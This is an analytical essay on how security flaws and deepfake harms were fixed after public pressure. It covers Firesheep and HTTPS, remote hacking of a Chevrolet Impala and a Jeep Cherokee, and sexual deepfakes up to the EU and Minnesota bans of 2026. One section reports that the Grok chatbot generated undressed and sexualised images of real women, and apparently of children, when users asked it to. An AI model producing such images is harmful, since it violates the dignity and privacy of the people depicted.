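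Some of the delay had legitimate causes. A first secure connection needs two extra round trips between browser and server, according to Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013). For a user in Jakarta, where each round trip to the company's data centre in Oregon took 300 milliseconds, that could add 600 milliseconds. Facebook reduced the wait by placing equipment closer to its users. It also had to get outside app developers to upgrade, and gave them 150 days.

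Some of the response focused on public Wi-Fi or Firesheep itself instead of the websites at fault. Butler and Gallagher complained of headlines that told people to avoid public Wi-Fi. Other programmers released tools to detect Firesheep or jam it with junk data, and Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging it as a threat. These tools did not protect cookies from someone who used a different program.

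The fix has lasted on sites that encrypted by default, as a one-off change should. In *Staying at forefront of email security*, Lidzborski (2014) announced that Gmail would always use HTTPS from then on, with no way to turn it off. In 2013 Facebook still could not encrypt about a fifth of the traffic to its mobile site, because some older phones and mobile networks did not fully support HTTPS.

### Gmail, falling costs and Tunisia

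Gmail's switch to default encryption is the best evidence that a site could act without a viral demonstration. *Dear Google* (Zimmer, 2009) describes an open letter, signed by 38 researchers in June 2009, that asked Google to encrypt its mail, documents and calendar by default. EFF reported that Google replied within days that it was planning tests. On 12 January 2010, *Default https access for Gmail* (Schillace, 2010) announced the change and attributed it to several months of research on the trade-off between security and speed. Prince (2010) noted that the move followed the revelation of repeated attempts to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google had promised its tests long before that revelation, so the attack may have affected the date more than the decision.

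Soghoian, who wrote the letter, had picked Google because it would be the easiest to persuade. It "already offered HTTPS — just not by default", he said in *Google's E-Mail, Cloud Security Criticized*, and he hoped other firms would follow. Google also had a commercial reason to listen because it sold Gmail to businesses. So a warning can be enough to make a firm act when the fix is easy and its customers care. LinkedIn, by contrast, saw the harm as somebody else's problem when it answered Perry.

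Once Gmail had switched to encryption, other sites could no longer easily argue that it was too expensive. Google reported that it had needed no additional machines and that encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on the servers involved. Richard Esguerra of the EFF cited these figures against sites that were reluctant to switch. Microsoft had announced full encryption for Hotmail before Firesheep came out, so the industry was already moving. But an engineer interviewed in KQED's *Don't Get Hacked by Firesheep Over Open Wi-Fi* pointed out that switching could still be expensive, because developers who had assumed for years that HTTP was safe had built that assumption into their software.

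Falling costs had made Kingdon's "ready solution" available by early 2010, but they do not explain why Facebook announced its plans in the two weeks after Firesheep rather than in the nine months before it.

Events in Tunisia came too late to explain that announcement, but they may have led Facebook to release the option sooner. According to OpenNet Initiative's *The Inside Story of How Facebook Responded to Tunisian Hacks* (2011), Facebook's security chief began to see reports on Christmas Day 2010 that someone was breaking into Tunisian protesters' accounts. Internet providers in the country appeared to be intercepting passwords on a large scale. Facebook responded by sending all requests from Tunisia to an encrypted server, Threatpost (2011) reported. Within weeks, it offered the encryption option to everyone, and eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*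 linked this to the events in Tunisia. Facebook's announcement of the option, reproduced by PogoWasRight, recommended it for coffee shops, airports, libraries and schools, where Firesheep worked.

Firesheep's part in the later defaults is harder to establish. By February 2012, Twitter had received Schumer's letter and nearly a year of criticism for leaving its setting off. Schumer's appeal was hardly a separate cause, since he used Firesheep to make his point. Facebook's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over privacy failures may have been a separate cause of its switch. The commission confirmed the settlement in the summer before the switch began, and Dark Reading's *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default* mentions the case alongside the change.

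### The charge of arming amateurs

Commenters had objected in 2008 that Cookie Monster armed "script kiddies", amateurs who run attacks that others have written. One pointed out that Ralph Nader had campaigned against the unsafe Chevrolet Corvair without ramming into one. The Harvard Crimson's *A Woolly Decision* (2010) made a similar case against Butler. It agreed that the sites should have fixed the flaw long before, but argued that he should have announced the tool, warned that he would release it soon and given them time to act.

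In *Firesheep, a week later*, Butler replied that similar tools had existed for years, so Facebook and Twitter had knowingly left their users at risk. He also rejected the idea that a program turns innocent people evil. His reply is convincing about the companies but less so about amateurs. If criminals already had such tools, the people who gained most from Firesheep were curious classmates and colleagues who had never had one, and some of them were bound to try it.

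Perry had already tried something close to the Crimson's alternative. He announced his tool, wrote to the sites and held back the general release, but most of the sites did not answer. However, the tool he was threatening to release was for specialists. A deadline combined with a video of the sidebar might have worked on Facebook, but nobody tried that.

Butler's release of Firesheep exposed users before the sites had protected them. Facebook users waited three months for an official HTTPS setting, and Twitter users waited about five. In the meantime, their main protection was a browser add-on such as the EFF's HTTPS Everywhere. It gained more than 50,000 users in the first days, fewer than half the number who had downloaded Firesheep in just over a day. Nobody counted the stolen sessions. In a second post under the same title, Butler reported fewer than a dozen public messages from Idiocy,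 a copycat tool that hijacked Twitter accounts to post a warning, but people who used Firesheep to read someone's private messages would have left no such trace. A single case isn't enough to weigh faster fixes against extra attacks, though economists have tried to do so across many published flaws.

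## Remote control of cars, 2010 to 2015

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that run its engine, brakes, locks and radio. They exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus. By 2010 many cars also had a built-in mobile phone connection, such as the one General Motors (GM) used for OnStar, its emergency and navigation service. Before cars had these connections, an attacker had to be in or beside the car, and could already do a lot of damage there with ordinary tools, so carmakers had little reason to defend the internal network against outsiders.

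In May 2010, Stefan Savage of the University of California San Diego, Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington and their teams published a paper showing that an attacker with a computer connected to an ordinary sedan's internal network, the CAN bus, could stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. In a press release, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), UC San Diego advised owners not to be overly concerned yet, but called the work a wake-up call. Critics objected that someone with that much access could simply cut a cable, as Valasek and Miller (2015) recount in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*.

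A second paper, published in 2011, answered the objection by describing an attack over the telephone. The car's OnStar computer accepted calls and, when it detected certain tones, exchanged data like an old-fashioned modem. A flaw in its login check let the researchers in after an average of 128 calls. They then sent more data than the computer had set aside memory for, which let them run their own program and send messages to the brakes and engine. They could also carry out the attack by playing audio from an iPod into an office phone. In one test, they sent the same command to two cars more than 1,000 miles apart. For safety, the command only made the cars chime.

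The researchers wrote that they wanted carmakers to avoid the computer industry's mistake of waiting for high-profile attacks before taking security seriously. In spring 2010, they had privately told GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about their findings. They shared the working code only with GM, and neither paper named the car, a 2009 Chevrolet Impala.

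### GM's repair

GM took almost five years to protect all the affected cars, according to a September 2015 WIRED article. In 2011 it had its phone carrier, Verizon, block OnStar computers from connecting to any server except GM's own. The researchers soon found that the block failed about once in every 10 or 12 restarts of the Impala. One of them, Stephen Checkoway, estimated that GM had sold at least two million cars with that version of OnStar. If they all behaved like the Impala, about 170,000 or more were open to attack at any moment, and an attacker could have found them by dialling numbers automatically.

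GM adjusted the block, but the researchers got past it again for a television documentary in 2012. From November 2014 to early 2015, GM sent a software update to the cars over the same phone network. This surprised the researchers, who had thought only a dealer could update those computers.

GM's head of product cybersecurity, Jeff Massimilla, said the company was not organised to deal with such a threat in 2010, and that the OnStar computers had not been built for remote updates. Savage largely accepted this. He told WIRED that the problem was new to regulators, carmakers and suppliers, and that publicity might have helped criminals rebuild the attack while GM could not stop it. He had seen no evidence that anyone did so in those five years, though he could not rule out secret use by a government.

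GM could not update its cars remotely, which made a repair expensive, but it could still have called them in to dealers. Fiat Chrysler, which could not update its radios wirelessly either, did roughly that in 2015. BMW is a better comparison for GM. In early 2015 a German automobile club found that a fake phone tower could unlock BMWs, and the company sent a fix over the air to 2.2 million cars, as Fox News reported that February. BMW announced the flaw after fixing it, and no viral demonstration came first. Cheap remote updates probably explain much of the difference between the two companies, although unlocking a door is also a smaller problem than disabling the brakes.

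NHTSA's inaction is harder to assess. Savage said his team briefed many government agencies but didn't tell them the car's make and model. If NHTSA was one of them, it knew that such an attack was possible but not that GM was the company to ask for a recall.

### A disguised Impala on television

On 8 February 2015 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed the correspondent Lesley Stahl driving the Impala in a car park while a researcher turned on the wipers, sounded the horn and disabled the brakes. The researchers had taped over the car's logos. The demonstration had a national audience, but GM issued no recall.

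Fox News reported the next day that a GM spokeswoman had identified the disguised car as a 2009 Impala. Another spokeswoman said that newer versions of OnStar were safe from this kind of attack and that GM had found a solution for the older version, but she could not confirm that the company had installed it.

GM's update was well under way by then. UC San Diego's *UW-UCSD Project Demonstrates Wireless Car Hacking for TV Newsmagazine* (2015) dates the filming to August 2014, three months before the update began, while other accounts put the filming in late 2014 or only weeks before the broadcast. Whichever date is right, by February a recall would have brought in many cars that GM had already repaired or was about to repair. That is a reasonable explanation for GM's decision, but it doesn't explain why the public didn't demand a recall, because the public didn't know about the update. In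 July GM still would not say whether it had completed a fix, and Fox News found no service notice about one for the Impala.

Charlie Miller, who was then preparing his own demonstration, blamed the setting. The test took place on a closed course in an unnamed car. "People couldn't relate it to real life", he said in Packet Storm's *We're Just At The Beginning Of The Auto Hacking Era*.

### The Jeep on the highway

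Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive had already tried naming the cars they hacked. In 2013 they showed that a laptop plugged into a Ford Escape or a Toyota Prius could make it brake or steer, and they published the commands. Carmakers replied, as they had in 2010, that the attack required physical access. Toyota added that it was concentrating on remote attacks and believed its systems were secure. The pair decided to do it remotely "since the manufacturers blew us off", Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

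They studied the designs of many cars and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because its radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks. The radio was part of Uconnect, an entertainment system that connected to the Sprint phone network. A port left open to outside connections let them into the radio from anywhere in the country with a Sprint signal. They then rewrote the software on a second chip so it would pass their commands to the car.

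On 21 July 2015 the magazine published an article and video by its reporter Andy Greenberg, who had driven the Jeep on a St. Louis highway while Miller and Valasek controlled it from ten miles away. They turned up the stereo, ran the wipers and cut the transmission. Later they disabled the brakes, which they could do only at low speed, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

Fiat Chrysler had known about parts of the problem for much longer. The dates below come from the chronology that its American company, FCA US (2015), filed with the regulator, from the researchers' timeline, and from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened an investigation into the recall.

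| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Outside testers find the open port |
| July 2014 | The company begins closing it on new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report an exposed service in the radio |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the car's network, and that they will present this in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the exposed service is reachable over the phone network |
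| 14 July | The company approves a free update for owners |
| 15 July | It tells NHTSA |
| 16 July | It releases the update |
| 20 July | NHTSA receives the researchers' paper |
| 21 July | The article appears, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 23 July | Sprint blocks the port nationwide, and the company agrees to a recall |

Claims Journal (2015) counted 18 months between the January 2014 test and the call to NHTSA. A company spokesman said in reply that nobody had known the precise means of the attack before July 2015. An open port is a much smaller discovery than control of the brakes, and in January 2014 the company may not have seen how one could lead to the other. But by May 2015, two months before the company offered owners of older cars a repair, the researchers had told it about each main step, and it had been closing the port on new cars for a year.

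### How the regulator got its recall

Fiat Chrysler planned a technical service bulletin rather than a recall. The bulletin, a notice used mainly by dealers, would be accompanied by letters to owners and a software download. Like Facebook after Firesheep, the company had made protection optional. Owners had to copy the software onto a USB drive and install it, or visit a dealer.

*Two technology researchers hacked wirelessly into a Jeep Cherokee* (Kessler, 2015) describes talks between Fiat Chrysler and NHTSA through the weekend of 18 July. American law requires a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA officials thought an attack that could make a driver lose control met that standard. A recall would also require the company to report regularly on how many cars it had repaired. Shortly after the article came out, the company still planned to contact the owners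 of only 471,000 vehicles, according to *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015). On 24 July it announced a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, the first recall for a hacking risk.

The company never conceded a defect. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) describes the recall as voluntary and argues that Sprint's block had already ended the long-range danger. According to the report, the remaining risk came from attackers within about 30 metres and affected only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to an in-car Wi-Fi hotspot. Sprint's block was arguably more important than the recall, since it protected every car at once without any action by owners.

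Public alarm over the video cannot have started the recall process, although the coverage may have helped push the company to agree. Fiat Chrysler released its update five days before the demonstration became public, and NHTSA asked for the recall on the day the article appeared, after days of talks. The researchers' plan to publish mattered more at the start. Fiat Chrysler said it contacted NHTSA after the researchers told it that they would publicise the flaw at the Black Hat security conference. Because the talk had a fixed date and would name the car, the company had to either tell the regulator itself or let the regulator learn from the press.

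Fiat Chrysler and NHTSA also had unusual reasons to act quickly. NHTSA was already pursuing the company over 23 badly handled recalls that covered more than 11 million vehicles, and the company agreed to a $105 million penalty within days of the Jeep recall. Government auditors had also criticised NHTSA for responding slowly to other defects. A carmaker with a clean record and a more relaxed regulator might have avoided a recall by issuing only the service bulletin.

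FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 recalled vehicles, or 98.6%, as repaired or not in need of repair by July 2017, up from 38% in October 2015. The company had missed some cars at first and added 7,810 Jeep Renegades in August 2015. NHTSA also checked whether Harman, the radio's manufacturer, had sold radios with the same weakness to other carmakers. It concluded that Harman had not and closed the investigation in January 2016, SC Magazine reported.

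The article also changed what drivers noticed. NHTSA and the company received 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them after the article appeared, according to the regulator's closing summary, *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*. Most reports concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning, and investigators did not confirm a hack in any of them. The availability heuristic would predict this, because people who can easily picture a hacked car are more likely to suspect hacking when an ordinary fault occurs.

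### Does the product need a name?

GM's delay convinced Miller and Valasek that they needed a big public display. Miller told WIRED that the universities' work "didn't have the impact we wanted to have". A company whose product nobody can identify loses no sales and gets no calls from worried owners. Savage came to partly agree. In August 2015 his team hacked cars through a gadget that insurers ask drivers to plug into their dashboards, and this time they named every company involved. He said carmakers no longer had the excuse of ignorance.

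Yet naming the Ford and the Toyota in 2013 did not lead to a recall, because the companies could say that the attacker had to be inside the car. Naming the Impala in February 2015 did not lead to one either, when GM had a repair under way. With the Jeep, the researchers named a car that anyone could buy, attacked it from a distance and announced a date, while most of the affected cars on the road still had the flaw. Any of these factors could have mattered, and there are too few cases to tell which did. The BMW repair suggests that a company may need no public pressure when the fix costs it little.

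### Danger to other drivers

Greenberg had agreed to take part in the highway test, but the drivers around him had not. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* (2015) said the test put everyone nearby in "mortal danger". Greenberg's article described his fear when the Jeep slowed with traffic behind it, and reported that the pair had promised beforehand to do nothing life-threatening.

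Miller called the test completely safe and said the video had made it look worse than it was. He considered it no different from an ordinary breakdown, because Greenberg could still steer, had limited acceleration and could have reached the shoulder. But breakdowns on busy highways do cause crashes, and this one was deliberate. Miller also argued that the public and Chrysler would not have believed in the danger without the highway test. His evidence is that the *60 Minutes* test did not lead to a recall, but that test also differed from the Jeep test because the car's brand was hidden and a repair was already in progress. NHTSA had the researchers' paper the day before the video appeared. A closed-track test that identified the car as a Jeep, with the same conference date ahead, might have led to the same recall without putting other drivers at risk.

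The stunt may also have hurt other researchers. Joshua Corman, who lobbied carmakers to work with hackers through a group called I Am The Cavalry, told Packet Storm that at least two companies had dropped plans to announce such cooperation that August after their lawyers judged the video reckless. He did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Fiat Chrysler also objected to the release of attack code, according to Levin (2015). However, Sprint had blocked the long-range route by the time Miller and Valasek gave their talk in August.

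### From one recall to general rules

In the United States the recall did not lead to a general standard. Slides from NHTSA show that it had been asking for comments on the need for one since October 2014. On the day the article appeared, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required federal rules for car security, but Congress never passed it. NHTSA published voluntary guidance in 2016 and revised it in 2022. In August 2015 the industry set up a centre for sharing information about threats, but its trade groups had announced it a week before the article.

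A United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards for Europe, Japan and other countries adopted the main binding rule, UN Regulation 155, in June 2020. The rule took effect in January 2021. Authorities that apply it cannot approve a carmaker's new models unless the carmaker shows that it can find, monitor and respond to security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers. Including suppliers matters because the university teams had found in 2011 that almost all the Impala's flaws lay where one company's code met another's. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates, which GM had been badly prepared for.

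The European Union applied Regulation 155 to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024, twelve and fourteen years after the first warning. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car did not comply. China's mandatory standard took effect for new types in January 2026. The US Commerce Department issued a binding rule in January 2025 that bars, from model year 2027, connected-car software with links to China or Russia, but it does not set a general security standard.

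Researchers still find ways to control cars remotely. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described how a flaw in a website for Subaru employees had let them track, unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru had fixed the flaw within a day of their reporting it in November 2024. In April 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive showed that it could take over a 2020 Nissan Leaf and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving.

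Older cars like that Leaf are the larger gap in the rule's coverage. The average car in the EU is about twelve years old, so most cars on the road in 2026 predate the rule. If someone finds a flaw in one of them, a quick repair depends on whether the manufacturer built in a way to send updates and still supports the model.

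## Deepfakes: sexual images since 2017 and the fake Biden call of 2024

Most deepfakes have no manufacturer that could recall them, as carmakers can recall cars. In autumn 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the performers' faces replaced by those of famous actresses. His username became the word for any AI-made image, video or voice recording that imitates a real person.

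He trained one neural network to reduce pictures of two people to a compact description of pose and expression, and a separate network for each person to rebuild that person's face from the description. When he ran a frame of the performer through the first network and then the actress's network, he got the actress's face with the performer's expression. The method needed hundreds of photographs and hours of computing, so most early victims were celebrities. By 2025 an image generator needed one photograph and a typed sentence.

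### Early warnings about women and politics

Samantha Cole of Vice's technology site Motherboard described the videos in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* on 11 December 2017. By late January she was reporting on an app that automated the process, and Motherboard had found people using such tools on friends and classmates. Reddit closed the main forum, which had about 90,000 members, on 7 February 2018. Twitter and Pornhub announced bans the same week.

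The bans therefore came only eight weeks after Cole's article. But they did little for the women in the videos, because the people making the videos moved to dedicated websites. The largest, MrDeepFakes, stayed online until May 2025, when it lost a service provider.

In July 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron released a draft of *Deep Fakes*, the first long legal analysis of the problem. They described sexual exploitation and blackmail of individuals, and a longer list of harms to society, such as manipulated elections and damaged diplomacy. They also named the "liar's dividend", which is a guilty person's ability to dismiss a real video as fake once people know that videos can be faked. They rejected a general ban on deepfakes because altering images is often harmless or useful.

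Politicians were more interested in the harms to society, which a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had also stressed. That April BuzzFeed released a fake video of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, which millions of people watched. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, weeks after someone had, without using AI, slowed down a video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi to make her seem drunk. In December Congress ordered reports on foreign deepfakes and authorised a prize for detecting them, but none of these steps helped women get fake videos of themselves removed.

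By then, there was data on who was being harmed. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection tools, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the people in the pornographic videos were women. Four websites devoted to such videos had more than 134 million views in total. Deeptrace could count only what it found in public, so it would have missed most images that people shared privately at school or work.

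One reason to worry about political deepfakes first was that a country cannot easily rerun an election, so even an unlikely fake could do great damage. But the sexual and political harms overlapped. In April 2018, opponents of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread a fake pornographic video of her, and she later wrote that it had made her more cautious about what she said online.

A few states acted without waiting for a national scandal. Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images to deepfakes in July 2019, and that autumn California let victims sue. Texas criminalised deepfakes made to influence elections. The laws on sexual images were hard to use when the maker was anonymous or lived elsewhere, and few of the sites hosting the images had to do anything about them.

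### Taylor Swift and the Take It Down Act

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post drew more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name for two days. The news site 404 Media, which Cole co-founded, traced images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's Designer image generator. Microsoft closed the loopholes they had used. Both companies acted quickly, but their fixes covered only one celebrity's name and one tool.

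On 30 January 2024 four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate passed it without objection that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

The bill that became law, the Take It Down Act, had a different origin. In October 2023 a boy at a Texas school made fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and some of her friends. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it, later with Melania Trump's support. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, almost seven and a half years after Cole's first article.

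The Swift images probably made the bill easier to pass, but they explain little of its passage. Before they appeared, Representative Joseph Morelle had introduced a federal bill on sexual deepfakes in May 2023, and school cases were already in the news. Legislators also learned from Berry's story that a platform had left messages unanswered, which was a problem they could fix.

The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to report images, and must now remove reported images and known copies within 48 hours. The Act does not forbid companies from offering tools that make these images.

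### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, people on X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photographs of strangers to undress them. A user would reply to a woman's photograph asking Grok, for example, to put her in a bikini, and the @Grok account would post the altered picture below it. Making such images had usually required finding a special app or website. Now anyone could make them on a large social network, where the victim and her followers could see them.

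Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed the images that the @Grok account posted to X over 24 hours in early January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), she identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, which would be about 160,000 over the day. By her count, the other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Her figure for Grok covers one day near the peak and includes pictures in swimwear as well as nudity, but excludes images made privately in Grok's own app.

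The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) treats the 23,000 figure as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. That claim is too strong, because the figure is an extrapolation and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material. Australia's regulator had by then reviewed some reported images that may have shown children and found that they did not meet that definition.

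People had foreseen this harm too. When xAI launched a "spicy" mode for its video generator in August 2025, a reporter at The Verge got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, and consumer groups asked American authorities to investigate. xAI kept the product on sale. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

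Most of the January dates below come from Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Confirmed an investigation |
| 3 January | India's IT ministry | Demanded a report on corrective action |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Demanded an explanation from X |
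| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X | Limited @Grok's image-making to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Restricted access to Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X | Barred Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing |
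| 14 January | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Widened an inquiry into X to include xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |
| 6 February | British government | Brought the offence of creating such images into force |

Only some of these responses count as action, because an investigation doesn't require anyone to do anything until it ends in an order or a penalty. The two national blocks were binding and came about two weeks after the images began to spread. Both countries had restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards.

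X was under several pressures when it introduced its second restriction, the one that mattered most. In the previous five days, two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had begun an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) explained. Musk had been relaxed at first. He had asked Grok to put his head on a picture of someone in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn in *csam*, a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt.

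Britain could move quickly because it had already written the law. Sharing a sexual deepfake had been a crime there since 31 January 2024. In June 2025 Parliament had added an offence of creating or requesting one, but ministers had not brought it into force. They did so within weeks of the Grok images. In the United States the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again on 13 January. Cruz said the images clearly violated the Take It Down Act, but X's duty to remove reported images did not begin until May.

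### Enforcement through December 2026

The restrictions on Grok were incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform in June. xAI maintains that its image tool has "rigorous protections", and in July it began suing users it accuses of getting around them. Masnick and colleagues note that police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them.

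Regulators have acted more slowly against X than the police did against its users. Ofcom (2026) was still posting updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. On 3 December Vergnolle wrote of the Commission's case as still undecided. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks its service creates. X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and in one it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X's service or closely tied to it, so X should have assessed it. If she is right, the law was adequate and the Commission could have challenged the omission before anyone saw Grok's images of undressed strangers.

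American enforcement has so far consisted largely of warnings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Take It Down Act's platform duties, which took effect on 19 May 2026. The next day it sent letters to a dozen websites, according to *Tag*, a Newsroom America news listing. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints site if a platform doesn't respond within 48 hours.

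The European Union amended its AI Act to ban the tools themselves from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Providers of general image generators must build in safeguards such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but those nine sites had not closed in anticipation of the ban.

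### App stores and the October test

Many people get these tools through Apple's and Google's app stores, although both companies forbid them. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported on nudification apps in both stores twice in early 2026. Apple removed several in July after being accused in legal action of letting them stay (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

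For a third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, with parental controls on for one account of each pair. The researchers searched for the same 14 terms on every account, from "undress" to "AI photo editor", and downloaded and tested the first 15 apps for each term. Using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, they tried to undress a clothed woman with ordinary editing apps and to put her face on a naked body with face-swapping apps.

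Researchers' test accounts for 13-year-olds could download 135 "nudify" apps, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). With parental controls on, the Apple account could still download 24 of them and the Google account 51. Both stores blocked searches for the most obvious words, but they set age ratings largely from what developers say about their own apps. Apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores kept working on the test phones.

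The group also reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, but someone who downloads a photo editor may never use it to undress anybody. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the tally includes apps that only added bikinis or lingerie. The test shows how easily a teenager could find such apps but not how many teenagers use them.

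Apple changed its rules three days after the group asked it for comment, and before the report came out on 19 October. It explicitly prohibited apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. In the Jeep case, Fiat Chrysler likewise released its update shortly before the researchers were due to publish. Apple had already banned nudification apps in general terms, so the change mattered only if it led to better checks. Two weeks later, researchers described a network of more than 400 apps and websites, some of which looked like innocent tools until installed (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

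Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their platforms. Pressuring the app stores may work better than pressuring hundreds of developers, who can rename an app and submit it again.

### Haste, breadth and the Minnesota lawsuit

Legislators who act after a shock have strong support and little time, and critics say they write bad laws. The main test is now a Minnesota law, the first of its kind in the United States, which took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. The penalty is up to $500,000. Only one legislator voted against the law, according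 to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

xAI sued on 27 July. It argued that the law is overbroad, which in American free speech law means that it forbids a substantial amount of protected expression along with what the state may legitimately ban. A rule that turns on what a picture shows could catch an adult who alters a photograph of herself, or an artist with a willing model. The EU avoided part of this problem by making consent the test. In Masnick, in *nudify*, a Techdirt post from July, the blog's founder agreed with xAI about the law while condemning its product. He called the ban badly drafted and pretty clearly unconstitutional, and thought it would let Musk pose as a free speech martyr. The US Justice Department also supported xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

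Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September, calling it "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. But he relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and did not discuss whether the company's free speech argument was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), so no court has yet explained whether the law is too broad.

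Haste probably doesn't explain the wording. Minnesota legislators had introduced the bill early in 2025, after a man used a nudification site on photographs of dozens of women he knew, and they had held hearings on it months before the Grok images. California's legislature had also been working on a bill against deceptive election deepfakes since February 2024, five months before Musk shared a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal and signed the bill in September, but a federal judge blocked most of it two weeks later because it also restricted parody and criticism. In both states the shock seems to have sped up the vote more than the drafting, although it may also have discouraged anyone from asking for a narrower text.

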